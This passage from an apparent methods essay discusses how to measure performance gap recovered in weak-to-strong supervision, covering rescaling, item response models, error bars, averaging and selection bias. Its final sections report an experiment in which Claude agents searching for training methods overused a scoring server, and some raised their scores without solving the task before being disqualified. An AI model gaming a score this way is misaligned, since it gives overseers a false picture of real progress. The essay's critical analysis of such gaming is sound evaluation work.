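The scale also affects published results. In the sandwiching experiments by Bowman and colleagues, people with a model recovered 0.55 of the gap on MMLU and 0.63 on QuALITY. In log error rate, both figures are 0.38 (our calculations), so the apparent advantage on QuALITY depends on counting each percentage point equally.

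### Item response models

A more elaborate approach is to estimate each model's ability from which questions it answers, taking their difficulty into account. Psychologists developed item response models to do this for people. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, use the simplest version, in which the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

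1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A computer estimates the abilities and difficulties together from the results of many models. Sun and colleagues used 12 language models of very different sizes for most of their 25 benchmarks.

Under this formula, the log-odds of a correct answer are θ − b. If every question were equally difficult, b would cancel from the gain and the gap, so PGR in log-odds would equal PGR in ability, however hard the questions were. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so the two are only approximately equal.

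The ability scale is also partly a convention. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (Choi, 2026) explains that if the scale is stretched unevenly and the question parameters are adjusted to match, the model predicts exactly the same answers, so no amount of test data can determine which scale is right. Changing the scale's zero point or unit doesn't affect PGR, but stretching the scale unevenly does.

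The bigger problem near the top is that questions provide little information about ability. In the formula above, that information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. A question that a model has a 98% chance of answering correctly is about a thirteenth as informative as one it has a 50% chance of answering correctly (our calculation). *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports the same pattern with a more complicated model of benchmark questions. Many questions provided almost no information, and the lack of information was worst for the weakest and strongest models.

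The standard method gives an infinite ability estimate to a model that answers every question correctly. Assumptions about how abilities are distributed can make the estimate finite, but two models with perfect scores still have identical data, so the test can't distinguish them. Choi showed this by simulating test-takers of increasing ability. When about a quarter of them had perfect scores, the number of different ability estimates among the top fifth had fallen from 369 to 43. A statistical model that limits ability to the range from 0 to 1 did no better than the ordinary one.

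Choi also tested how well both item response models and the raw percentage correct estimated performance on a whole bank of questions. When test-takers answered only 12 easy questions, the typical error was about 0.10 for the item response models and 0.24 for the raw percentage. When a very able group answered the whole bank, the raw percentage had the smallest error, at 0.054 against 0.068 and 0.094. In most weak-to-strong experiments, all three models being compared answer the same questions, so an item response model has little to correct and may add error.

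METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has run into this problem with its time horizons. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but it could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, and the newsletter Understanding AI reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

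METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how estimates can go wrong when a test has too few hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its rare failures on very easy tasks made the fitted curve too flat, which moved the 50% point to longer tasks. Reasonable alternative curves gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks.

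Where a system reveals the probability a model gives to each option, researchers can get more information from the same questions by using the probability of the correct option instead of a simple right or wrong. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines both kinds of result in one item response model. The probabilities could distinguish two models with the same accuracy, but a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate. The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used, for example, reinforces the student's own confident predictions, so it could raise such a score without correcting any answers.

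### Whether weaker models catch up

Bounded measures such as accuracy have a maximum, while unbounded ones such as the log error rate can keep rising. Fogelson and colleagues show that the choice between them can determine whether cheaper models appear to catch up with the best ones. They compare a developer whose spending on computing power grows exponentially with one whose spending stays fixed. Better hardware and algorithms help both keep improving, but at different rates. On any bounded measure, the gap between them eventually shrinks to zero. On an unbounded measure, it usually persists or grows, unless the measure rises extremely slowly with computing power.

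Suppose two models both start with an error rate of 20%, which halves every year for one and every two years for the other. After two years, their error rates are 5% and 10%, and after eight years they are 0.08% and 1.25%. Over those six years, the difference in accuracy falls from 5 percentage points to 1.2, but the weaker model goes from making twice as many errors as the stronger one to making 16 times as many (our calculations).

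Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on the use. Fogelson and colleagues note that any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so further gains by the best programs make no difference to someone who only wants to beat people. They also give an example from alignment, in which a model misbehaves less often on a test as it becomes more capable, but each instance does so much more harm that the expected harm rises.

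PGR has the same ambiguity. Suppose that a student always makes half as many errors as its supervisor, whose error rate is 20%. As the strong model improves, the ceiling's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2% and then 0.02%. PGR in accuracy then goes from 0.56 to 0.51 to 0.50. It can't fall below 0.50, because halving the errors covers half the distance to a perfect score, and the ceiling can't be higher than a perfect score. PGR in log error rate goes from 0.30 to 0.15 to 0.10 and continues towards zero (our calculations). Weak supervision therefore seems to hold up as strong models improve when PGR is measured in accuracy, but falls further behind when it is measured in log error rate.

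The theorems by Fogelson and colleagues describe only the long run. Even on a bounded measure, the gap may widen for years before it closes.

### Harder questions and second scales

The most direct remedy for saturation is to add questions that the ceiling model often gets right and the supervisor often gets wrong. This widens the gap, but it can also change what PGR measures. When PGR is calculated from accuracy, the score for a whole test is the average of the scores for its parts, weighted by how much each part contributes to the gap. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling model score 80%, 90% and 98% on 100 questions. If we add 100 hard questions on which they score 20%, 25% and 60%, PGR falls from 0.56 to 0.26 (our calculation). The new score mostly reflects the hard questions, where the student recovered only 0.125 of the gap, so it isn't a more precise estimate of the old one.

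The difficulty of the new questions also matters. Sun and colleagues found that 8 of their 25 benchmarks had an empty stretch, with no questions across at least a tenth of the difficulty range. If a model improves only within such a stretch, the test will not detect it. In their method, BenchFill, a language model rewrites existing questions to a chosen difficulty and experts review the results. Adding three questions per benchmark reduced the total size of the three largest empty stretches by 21% to 39%. But BenchFill targets difficulties between those of existing questions, so a saturated test would still need questions harder than any it has.

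Researchers can also report PGR on a hard subset of an existing test, if they choose the subset without using the answers of the models they are comparing. If they keep only the yes-or-no questions that the supervisor got wrong, W is zero, and a student that guesses at random scores about 50%. If the ceiling model gets 90% of these questions right, that student's PGR is 0.56 (our calculation). Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the subset using difficulty ratings from other models, or labels such as school grade, that they fix before the experiment.

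Some popular precautions against saturation seem to do little. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference between multiple-choice and open-ended tests, or between public and private ones, although only 4 of the 60 tests were private. Larger tests were less saturated. Tests written by experts also seemed less saturated, but they differed in age from the others, so that comparison is less certain.

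Reporting PGR on a second scale takes little extra work. A result that holds in both accuracy and log error rate doesn't depend on how much weight the last few errors get. If the result differs between the two scales, the researchers need to explain which kind of improvement matters for the task. They should name their main scale before they see the results. They should also report W, S and C with the number of questions, so that readers can calculate PGR on other scales. When the ceiling model gets everything right, the logarithmic scales can't be used, and the number of errors each model made is more informative than any of the ratios.

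## Small gaps, noisy ratios and averages

Every PGR is calculated from three measured scores, each of which would have been slightly different on another set of test questions. Dividing by the gap magnifies these errors, so PGR can be very uncertain even when the three scores are fairly precise.

### The standard error of PGR

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the measured score and the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For an accuracy a on n independent questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

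√(a(1 − a) / n).

A score of 75% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score contains the true score about 95% of the time.

To find what each score contributes to the error in PGR, we multiply its standard error by the rate, derived earlier, at which PGR changes with that score. If the three errors are independent, the square of the combined standard error is the sum of the squares of these contributions:

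SE(PGR) ≈ √[SE(S)² + (1 − PGR)² SE(W)² + PGR² SE(C)²] / (C − W)

The table applies this to two invented experiments with 1,000 questions each (our calculations).

| W | S | C | Gap | PGR | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 85% | 25 points | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.47 to 0.73 |
| 80% | 83% | 85% | 5 points | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.03 to 1.17 |

The square root is about 1.6 points in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second, so the difference in precision comes entirely from the gap. The second result is consistent both with a student that barely improved on its supervisor and with one that beat the ceiling. The second experiment would need nearly 20,000 questions to be as precise as the first.

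Even a test on 10,000 images can leave doubt about whether two PGRs really differ. Burns and colleagues used a test of that size when they had AlexNet supervise two vision models. PGR was 0.578 for the smaller model, with a gap of 7.1 points, and 0.415 for the larger one, with a gap of 18.3 points. By the formula, the standard errors are about 0.08 and 0.03. The difference between the two PGRs is 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.09, so it could be due to chance (our calculations). The PGR of 1.268 that Shi and colleagues reported on 500 MATH questions has a standard error of about 0.36.

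### When the gap might be zero

The formula treats PGR as a linear function of each score, which works when the errors are small compared with the gap. If the measured gap is 3 points with a standard error of 2, the true gap could be close to zero, and dividing by it could give almost any value. If the true ceiling is below the true floor, PGR also changes sign.

In *Ratios*, a guide for researchers in psychology and neuroscience, Franz (2007) explains that a ratio has no expected value or variance if its denominator is normally distributed, because denominators near zero produce such extreme results. In the worst case, the average of many such ratios is no more informative than any one of them.

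The statistician Edgar Fieller worked out an interval that copes with this. If r is the true PGR, the true gain equals r times the true gap, so the quantity

S − W − r(C − W)

should be zero apart from sampling error. Fieller's method tries every possible r and keeps those for which this quantity is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. When r is very large, the gain hardly matters, and the check is really about whether the gap differs from zero. If it doesn't differ clearly, the method can't reject any very large r, positive or negative, and the interval has no end.

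von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, distinguish three outcomes. The interval can be an ordinary one, it can cover everything except a middle stretch, or it can cover every number. This table compares Fieller's method with the approximation, again for 1,000 questions and independent errors (our calculations).

| W | S | C | Approximation | Fieller's method |
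|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 85% | 0.47 to 0.73 | 0.47 to 0.73 |
| 80% | 83% | 85% | 0.03 to 1.17 | −0.13 to 1.40 |
| 80% | 82% | 83% | −0.32 to 1.65 | Every value |
| 80% | 88% | 83% | 0.09 to 5.24 | Below −15.3 or above 1.37 |

In the third row, the experiment provides no information about PGR at the 95% level. In the fourth, the student clearly beat both of the other models, so PGR can't be between 0 and 1. But it could be large and positive, if the ceiling's true performance is slightly above the supervisor's, or large and negative, if it is slightly below.

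An interval that covers every number is sometimes unavoidable. Franz cites a theorem that if a method always gives finite limits, its intervals can contain the true ratio far less often than they are supposed to. In one example from a 2002 study, where the denominator was only just significantly different from zero, Fieller's upper limit was 498, while every other method Franz tried put it below 10.

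Franz's simulations suggest that the approximation is good enough when the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its value. For PGR, that means a gap of more than three standard errors. The gap in the second row of the table falls just short, at 5 points with a standard error of 1.7.

### Three models, one set of questions

The calculations so far treat the errors as independent, as if each model had taken a different test, but all three models usually answer the same questions. If the test happens to contain many easy questions, all three scores go up together, and most of the error cancels in PGR. The formula for independent errors therefore usually makes PGR look less precise than it is.

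With question-level results, there is a simple way to account for this. For each question, write w, s and c for the three models' results, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and calculate

d = s − (1 − PGR)w − PGR × c.

The standard error of PGR is then the standard deviation of d, divided by the gap and by the square root of the number of questions. A question that all three models get right, or all get wrong, has a d of zero and adds no error.

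Here is one way the scores of 80%, 83% and 85% could arise on 1,000 shared questions.

| Models that answer correctly | Questions | d |
|---|---|---|
| All three, or none | 790 | 0 |
| Student and ceiling | 70 | 0.4 |
| Supervisor and ceiling | 40 | −1 |
| Supervisor and student | 30 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling only | 30 | −0.6 |
| Student only | 20 | 1 |
| Supervisor only | 20 | −0.4 |

The standard error is 0.20 instead of 0.29, and Fieller's interval narrows from [−0.13, 1.40] to [0.16, 1.04]. If the student had kept all of its supervisor's correct answers and added 30, and the ceiling model had kept all of the student's and added 20, the standard error would be 0.07 (our calculations). The same three accuracies can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on how much the models disagree.

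Readers of a published paper rarely have the question-level results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that on many tests the difference between two models' scores has about the same standard error as a single score. If this holds for all three pairs of models in a PGR experiment, then by our derivation

SE(PGR) ≈ SE(S) × √(1 − PGR + PGR²) / (C − W).

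For the example above, this gives 0.21. It is only a rough guide, especially when the supervisor is much less accurate than the ceiling model.

A paired bootstrap does the same by resampling. It draws 1,000 questions at random from the test with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all three models' results attached to each question. It calculates W, S, C and PGR from this sample, repeats the process several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the PGRs as the interval. Resampling each model's results separately would break the pairing and again assume independent errors. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a plain accuracy but allows it for complicated estimators, and PGR is a reasonable case for it because it is a ratio of differences between three models.

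The ordinary bootstrap always gives finite limits, so it fails in the same cases as the approximation. A gap of zero or less in more than 2.5% of the bootstrap samples is a warning sign. Franz recommends either Fieller's method or a bootstrap that resamples Fieller's test quantity instead of the ratio.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired comparison from two models to any number. In a test of six language models on 1,497 shared questions, pairing reduced the standard error of a difference by about a fifth. The method assumes that every pair of models agrees to the same degree after accounting for question difficulty. This is doubtful in a weak-to-strong experiment, because the student has learned from its supervisor's answers and may share more of the supervisor's errors than the ceiling model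 does. Calculating d for each question avoids this assumption.

Resampling also needs to keep related questions together. Burns and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no items, one per answer option they kept. A model that misunderstands the question may get all of these items wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that allowing for related questions multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and by 1.88 on mathematics problems translated into several languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples paraphrases of the same question as a group. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

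These methods need a reasonably large test. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars based on the normal distribution are usually far too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Many debate and sandwiching experiments with people are that small.

### Training again with another seed

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Training the same student again with another seed gives a different model and score. This variation is separate from the error due to the choice of questions, and researchers can't estimate one by measuring the other. Wang points out that repeated runs on the same test can agree closely even if the test happens to contain questions that suit one model.

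In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran each of their weak-to-strong experiments with three seeds. One task was to judge whether an answer to a science question was correct. Another, slot filling, was to pick out details such as a restaurant's name from a request to a home assistant. The table shows the results with OPT-1.3B, a small language model, as the only supervisor. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the seeds.

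| Task | Gap | Student's score | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science answers | 19.9 points | 80.7 ± 0.5 | 0.541 ± 0.026 |
| Slot filling | 8.3 points | 66.0 ± 5.9 | −0.066 ± 0.715 |

The spread in PGR is about 27 times as large for slot filling, mostly because the students' scores varied about 12 times as much. The narrower gap multiplied the difference by a further 2.4. With only three seeds, a 95% interval for the average PGR on slot filling runs from about −1.8 to 1.7 (our calculations).

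The reported spreads closely match the standard deviation of the student's score divided by a fixed gap. They therefore leave out variation from the floor, the ceiling and the choice of test questions. Franz calls dividing by a fixed gap the zero-variance method, because it treats the denominator as known exactly, and found that it can make intervals much too narrow. On the science task, with GPT2-Large as the supervisor, PGR varied by 0.034 between seeds. The choice of 1,000 test questions adds a standard error of about 0.06 by the rough rule above (our calculation), so the table omits the larger source of error.

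To measure all the variation from training, researchers need to retrain the supervisor, train a new student on its labels, and retrain the ceiling model for each run. If they retrain only the student, every PGR depends on the same supervisor, which may be unusually good or bad. They should average each of the three scores over the runs before calculating PGR, because averaging the PGRs from separate runs would give too much influence to any run that happened to have a small gap.

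Some of the remaining noise is easy to remove. A model that writes out its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, and averaging several attempts reduces this variation. Wang describes two models that were tested on 500 programming tasks at intervals during training. One was ahead throughout, but an unpaired bootstrap could not distinguish them. A paired bootstrap put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five successive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. However, averaging does not reduce the noise from the limited choice of questions, and it does not help with a classifier that always gives the same answer to a given question.

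### Means and pooled scores

Most papers report results for several tasks or model pairs, and the way they combine them can matter more than anything else in this section. Suppose that one task has a gap of 20 points and a gain of 10, and another has a gap of 2 points and a gain of −1. The PGRs are 0.50 and −0.50, and their mean is zero. Pooling adds up the gains and the gaps before dividing:

(10 − 1) / (20 + 2) = 0.41

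Each PGR counts in proportion to its gap, as with the parts of a single test, so the first task here counts ten times as much as the second.

The two summaries also differ in precision. Suppose the scores are 60%, 70% and 80% on the first task and 80%, 79% and 82% on the second, and each test has 1,000 questions. If the errors are independent, we calculate a standard error of 0.59 for the mean and 0.11 for the pooled score. Almost all of the uncertainty in the mean comes from the task with the 2-point gap, where ten fewer correct answers lower the mean as much as a hundred more correct answers on the other task raise it.

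Franz compares the same two approaches and strongly prefers dividing the averages to averaging the ratios, but that advice is for repeated measurements of a single ratio. If a technique really works better on some tasks than on others, the mean and the pooled score measure different things. The mean estimates how much of the gap the technique would recover on a typical task. The pooled score measures how much of the total gap it recovered across these particular tasks, and a few tasks with wide gaps can dominate it. Pooling also requires a common unit, since adding points of accuracy to points in a video game is meaningless.

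Averaging PGR over supervisors makes the score depend on which supervisors are included. When a student learns from several supervisors, Cui and colleagues calculate a PGR with each supervisor as the floor and report the mean. On slot filling, the best of their students trained by supervised learning on five supervisors' labels scored 72.1, against a ceiling of 74.8, and had a mean PGR of 0.668. The supervisors scored between 65.1 and 68.0. With the best of them as the floor, PGR would be about 0.60 (our calculation), which is the more useful figure for someone who could have used that supervisor alone. Adding a poor supervisor would raise the mean even if the student did not change.

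Differences in PGR between individual supervisors can also be hard to interpret. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, reports PGR for several supervisors and concludes that the variation between them offers no meaningful insight.

### What the median hides

Burns and colleagues report the median PGR over their 22 language tasks. This keeps a single task with a tiny gap from distorting the result, but it also hides failures. With 22 tasks, the median is halfway between the 11th and 12th ranked scores. If a technique had a PGR of 0.50 on 12 tasks and −1 on the other ten, the median would be 0.50 and the mean −0.18 (our calculation).

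This matters for their best-known result, in which the confidence loss raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. They also note that the loss helped little or made things worse on some datasets, which readers could not tell from the median alone. They publish the accuracy curves for all 22 tasks, so readers can look for these cases.

Medians of accuracy and of PGR don't fit together either, as this invented example shows.

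| Task | W | S | C | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 60 | 70 | 0.50 |
| Second | 60 | 62 | 90 | 0.07 |
| Third | 80 | 88 | 90 | 0.80 |
| Median | 60 | 62 | 90 | 0.50 |

Calculating PGR from the median accuracies gives 0.07. The mean of the three PGRs is 0.46, and the pooled score is 0.33 (our calculations).

In a chart of how early stopping affects PGR, Burns and colleagues show medians over all tasks and model pairs, but the error bars show the standard error of the mean, which measures uncertainty in the mean rather than the median. The results in the chart also share tasks, supervisors and ceiling models, so there are fewer independent observations than points.

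### Lessons from video games

Reinforcement learning researchers have dealt with the same problem for longer. They often test agents on dozens of Atari games and rescale each score so that a random player gets 0 and a human gets 1, which is the PGR formula with different endpoints. *The Arcade Learning Environment*, which introduced the games as a test in 2012, warned about averages. One learning method in its comparison looked much better than the rest because of a single game, Zaxxon.

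The gap between random and human scores varies widely between games. In the reference scores listed in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), a random player gets 0.1 points in Boxing and a human gets 12.1. In Private Eye, the scores are 24.9 and 69,571.3. An agent that scored 60.1 in Boxing would have a rescaled score of 5, while an extra 1,000 points in Private Eye would add only 0.014 (our calculations). A mean therefore mostly reflects games that are easy for machines and hard for people, as *The Reactor* (2017) points out. The median largely ignores the easiest and hardest games. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) found the median unreliable because it usually depended on a handful of games. The paper also added a second set of results with an older AI agent as the ceiling.

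Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much such averages vary. They trained five well-known methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small sets of runs to imitate published experiments, which mostly used three to five runs. Medians varied so much that estimating them precisely would take 50 to 100 runs. The medians were also biased, and for one method the expected median with 5 runs differed from the expected median with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of that method's lead over a rival.

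Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest. It uses more of the data than the median and needs fewer runs. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses it to limit the influence of games such as Boxing and Breakout. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend showing the share of runs that score above each possible value, so that readers can see failures that any single average would hide.

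The interquartile mean suits Atari better than it suits PGR. Atari's random and human scores are fixed constants that everyone uses, so an extreme result usually means the agent played far better than the human. In weak-to-strong experiments, researchers measure the floor and ceiling anew each time, and an extreme PGR may only mean that the measured gap was too small. In Franz's simulations, discarding the top and bottom quarters of a set of noisy ratios made their average less variable but did not remove its bias.

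To compute confidence intervals, Agarwal and colleagues resample the runs within each game but keep the list of games fixed, so the intervals describe performance on those games only. If 22 datasets are meant to represent language tasks in general, the bootstrap also has to resample the datasets, which usually widens the interval.

### Dropping pairs with small gaps

A simpler remedy is to exclude model pairs whose gap is below a minimum, such as 5 points. This makes the average much more stable, but it changes what the average describes. In the two-task example above, the filter would remove the task with the 2-point gap, which would hide the student's failure on that task and raise the mean PGR from zero to 0.50. A gap can also be small for reasons related to PGR, such as the supervisor being nearly as capable as the student. In the chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found their highest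 PGRs when the two models were close in size, so a minimum gap would probably remove some of the most favourable results.

Selecting on the measured gap also adds a bias. A pair whose true gap is below the minimum can pass only if the ceiling was measured too high, the floor too low, or both. Overestimating the ceiling lowers PGR, and underestimating the floor raises it. When the errors in the two scores are about equal in size, together they push PGR towards 0.5.

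Suppose the true floor is 80%, the true ceiling is 83% and each test has 1,000 questions, with independent errors. About one experiment in eight will have a measured gap of at least 5 points. In those experiments, the measured floor averages 78.5% and the measured ceiling 84.3%. Keeping only those experiments makes a poor technique look better and a good one look worse. Dividing the average gain by the average gap gives 0.41 when the true PGR is 0.30, and 0.72 when it is 0.90 (our calculations).

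Using a statistical test to select pairs does not avoid this. If researchers keep only the pairs whose gap is significantly different from zero, they keep exactly those for which Fieller's interval is bounded. Franz warns that intervals chosen this way can contain the true ratio much less than 95% of the time, because the method reaches 95% coverage only when its unbounded intervals are included.

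The bias from the choice of questions disappears if one set of questions decides which pairs to include and another set provides the scores. W and C don't depend on the technique, so researchers can make the decision before they train any students. They could fix a rule like this in advance:

1. Train the supervisor and the ceiling model for every pair, and test them on a set of selection questions as large as the main test.
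2. Include the pair if its gap on those questions is at least four times the gap's paired standard error.
3. Calculate W, S, C and PGR from the main test only, and keep every included pair whatever its gap turns out to be there.
4. Publish the three accuracies for the excluded pairs too, with a pooled score over all pairs that use the same unit.

Under Franz's limit, a gap of three standard errors would be enough. Requiring four leaves a margin, because when a pair only just passes, its true gap is probably smaller than the measured one. In the example with shared questions, the gap has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the minimum would be about 4.9 points and the pair would narrowly qualify (our calculation).

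The rule does not remove luck in training, because an unusually good ceiling run will raise the gap on both sets of questions. If training varies a lot between seeds, the selection step needs its own runs of the supervisor and ceiling model, which takes considerably more compute. For large models, it may be better to skip the filter and report the pooled score with an interval, because pooling already gives pairs with small gaps very little weight.

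## Selecting results by their score

Researchers usually train a student several times with different seeds, settings and methods, save checkpoints during training, and report the version that works best. If they choose that version by its score against ground truth, S goes up while W and C stay the same, so PGR rises.

Part of the rise is luck. A student's measured score includes some error from the particular test questions, and that error probably raised the score of the student who came out highest. Another part may be real, because different seeds produce models of different quality. But that part comes from picking one unusually good model, and the technique won't usually do as well.

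Suppose students trained with one technique have an average accuracy of 70%, with a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds. The choice of test questions adds an independent error to each student's score, also with a standard deviation of 1 point. If researchers train 20 students and keep the one that scores highest, we expect its score to be about 2.6 points above the average, with half of that coming from higher true accuracy and half from error due to the choice of questions. The table gives the resulting PGRs for two model pairs, one with endpoints of 60% and 80% and the other with endpoints of 67.5% and 72.5% (our calculations).

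| Student | Gap of 20 points | Gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Average seed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best of 20 seeds, on the test that picked it | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| The same student on new questions | 0.57 | 0.76 |

Selecting the best student adds 0.13 to PGR over the wide gap and 0.53 over the narrow one, where that student seems to beat the ceiling. The bias arises because the researchers search harder for a good student than for good reference models. If they also picked the best of 20 supervisors and the best of 20 ceiling models, and those scores varied as much as the students', all three scores would rise by 2.6 points and PGR would return to 0.50.

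A larger test would reduce the luck, but even then nobody could pick the best student this way on a task without known answers.

### Stopping at the best checkpoint

Burns and colleagues measured how much this second problem matters when they stopped training at the checkpoint with the best ground-truth score. In reward modelling, this typically raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, a relative increase of about half, since ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap. The gains on the language tasks, described earlier, were 10 to 15 points.

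Most of this gain was probably real, because students with much weaker supervisors often began to lose accuracy well before completing one pass through the training data. Burns and colleagues note that noisy evaluations may slightly overstate the best accuracies, but the extra points are mainly an estimate of how much a perfect stopping rule would add.

Choosing checkpoints by ground truth can also distort a comparison between techniques. When the two models in a pair differed greatly in size, stopping by ground truth instead of weak labels gained about 15 points with ordinary training but only about 5 with the confidence loss, which already makes students less likely to learn their supervisors' errors. Using the best ground-truth checkpoint for both would therefore make the advantage of the confidence loss look about 10 points smaller (our calculation).

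Burns and colleagues also scored their methods against ground truth many times during development, which is a slower way of selecting results by their score. They kept their largest model and many of the language tasks out of the tuning, which limited this effect too.

### The April 2026 experiment

Selection matters far more when software searches for the methods. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, AI agents looked for training methods that would raise PGR. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the gap between the models was large, the weak model did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours.

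The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The training data came from the preference datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test combined held-out examples from both with examples from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, to see whether the methods worked on a different kind of data.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, eliciting the strong model's own answers without labels, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one judge. The best PGR they reached was 0.23.

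Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as using the model's internal activations or reweighting the training data. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments, and shared findings and code. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that agents without starting directions quickly settled on similar ideas and scored much lower, at a little under three times the human score.

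### Comparing 0.23 with 0.97

The two scores come from the same model pair and the same test, so they have the same floor and ceiling. The difference of 0.74 therefore comes entirely from the students' accuracy. If the gap between floor and ceiling was 20 points, the agents' student was 14.8 points more accurate than the researchers' (our calculation).

The searches were much less alike. The researchers tuned four published methods, while the agents could invent their own and had the researchers' code to start from. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' 800 (our calculation). The comparison shows what each search produced, but not how well two people would have done with the same time and freedom.

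The agents could also submit any number of sets of predictions to a server that held the correct answers and returned a PGR for each set. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set "essentially" a validation set, used to choose between versions of a model. In the extreme case they describe, an agent trained models from many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

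Luck alone is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. If the agents submitted 1,000 versions, each with a true PGR of 0.23, the measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 0.23 for the best to reach 0.97 by chance. That is 4.6 points of accuracy over a 20-point gap, whereas a test of 2,000 questions would have a standard error of only about 1 point. But luck could easily explain the last part of the improvement. With an error of that size, the best of 100 equally good versions would score about 0.13 too high, so a method with a true PGR of 0.84 could appear to reach 0.97 (our calculations).

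These figures treat the submissions as independent, but they were not, because an agent could learn a little about the answers from each score and use that in its next attempt. Some agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the intended problem. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped this behaviour only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

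The ceiling may also have been too low for some of the agents' methods. One method, which scored 0.93, trained 16 versions of the student and combined their predictions. It also showed the models each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results. Both steps would probably help a model trained on correct labels too. If the ceiling was a single model tested in the ordinary way, some of the 0.93 came from combining predictions rather than from better use of the weak labels.

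### Whether the methods transferred

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' best methods on two new tasks, judging the correctness of solutions to mathematics problems and of computer programs. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate but could not add or remove parts of a method. The most effective method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the best human-tuned result on code. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, which were much poorer for code.

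This is the best evidence that the agents found methods that work beyond one test, but the new tasks used the same two Qwen models, so they don't show whether the methods work on another pair. Adjusting the settings could also have fitted the methods to the new data.

In a third test, Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, combines this estimate with the strong model's own preference, and trains the student on the corrected labels. It had a PGR of 0.78 on the Qwen pair, but on Sonnet 4 its best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

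Some accounts make this look like a failure of the method that scored 0.97. Anthropic's summary says the researchers tried the "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method had no significant effect in production. The technical account by Wen and colleagues identifies the method tested in production as the one that scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have been tested there. The 0.5 points can't be compared directly with either PGR, because they are points on a production evaluation, not a share of a gap.

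Wen and colleagues think the method transferred poorly because it depends on the strong model's preferences, which were too weak to correct many labels. They asked the model to choose between answers A and B with a single token, without letting it reason first, and they suspect that they failed to draw out what it knew. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on, and stop working where those features are missing.

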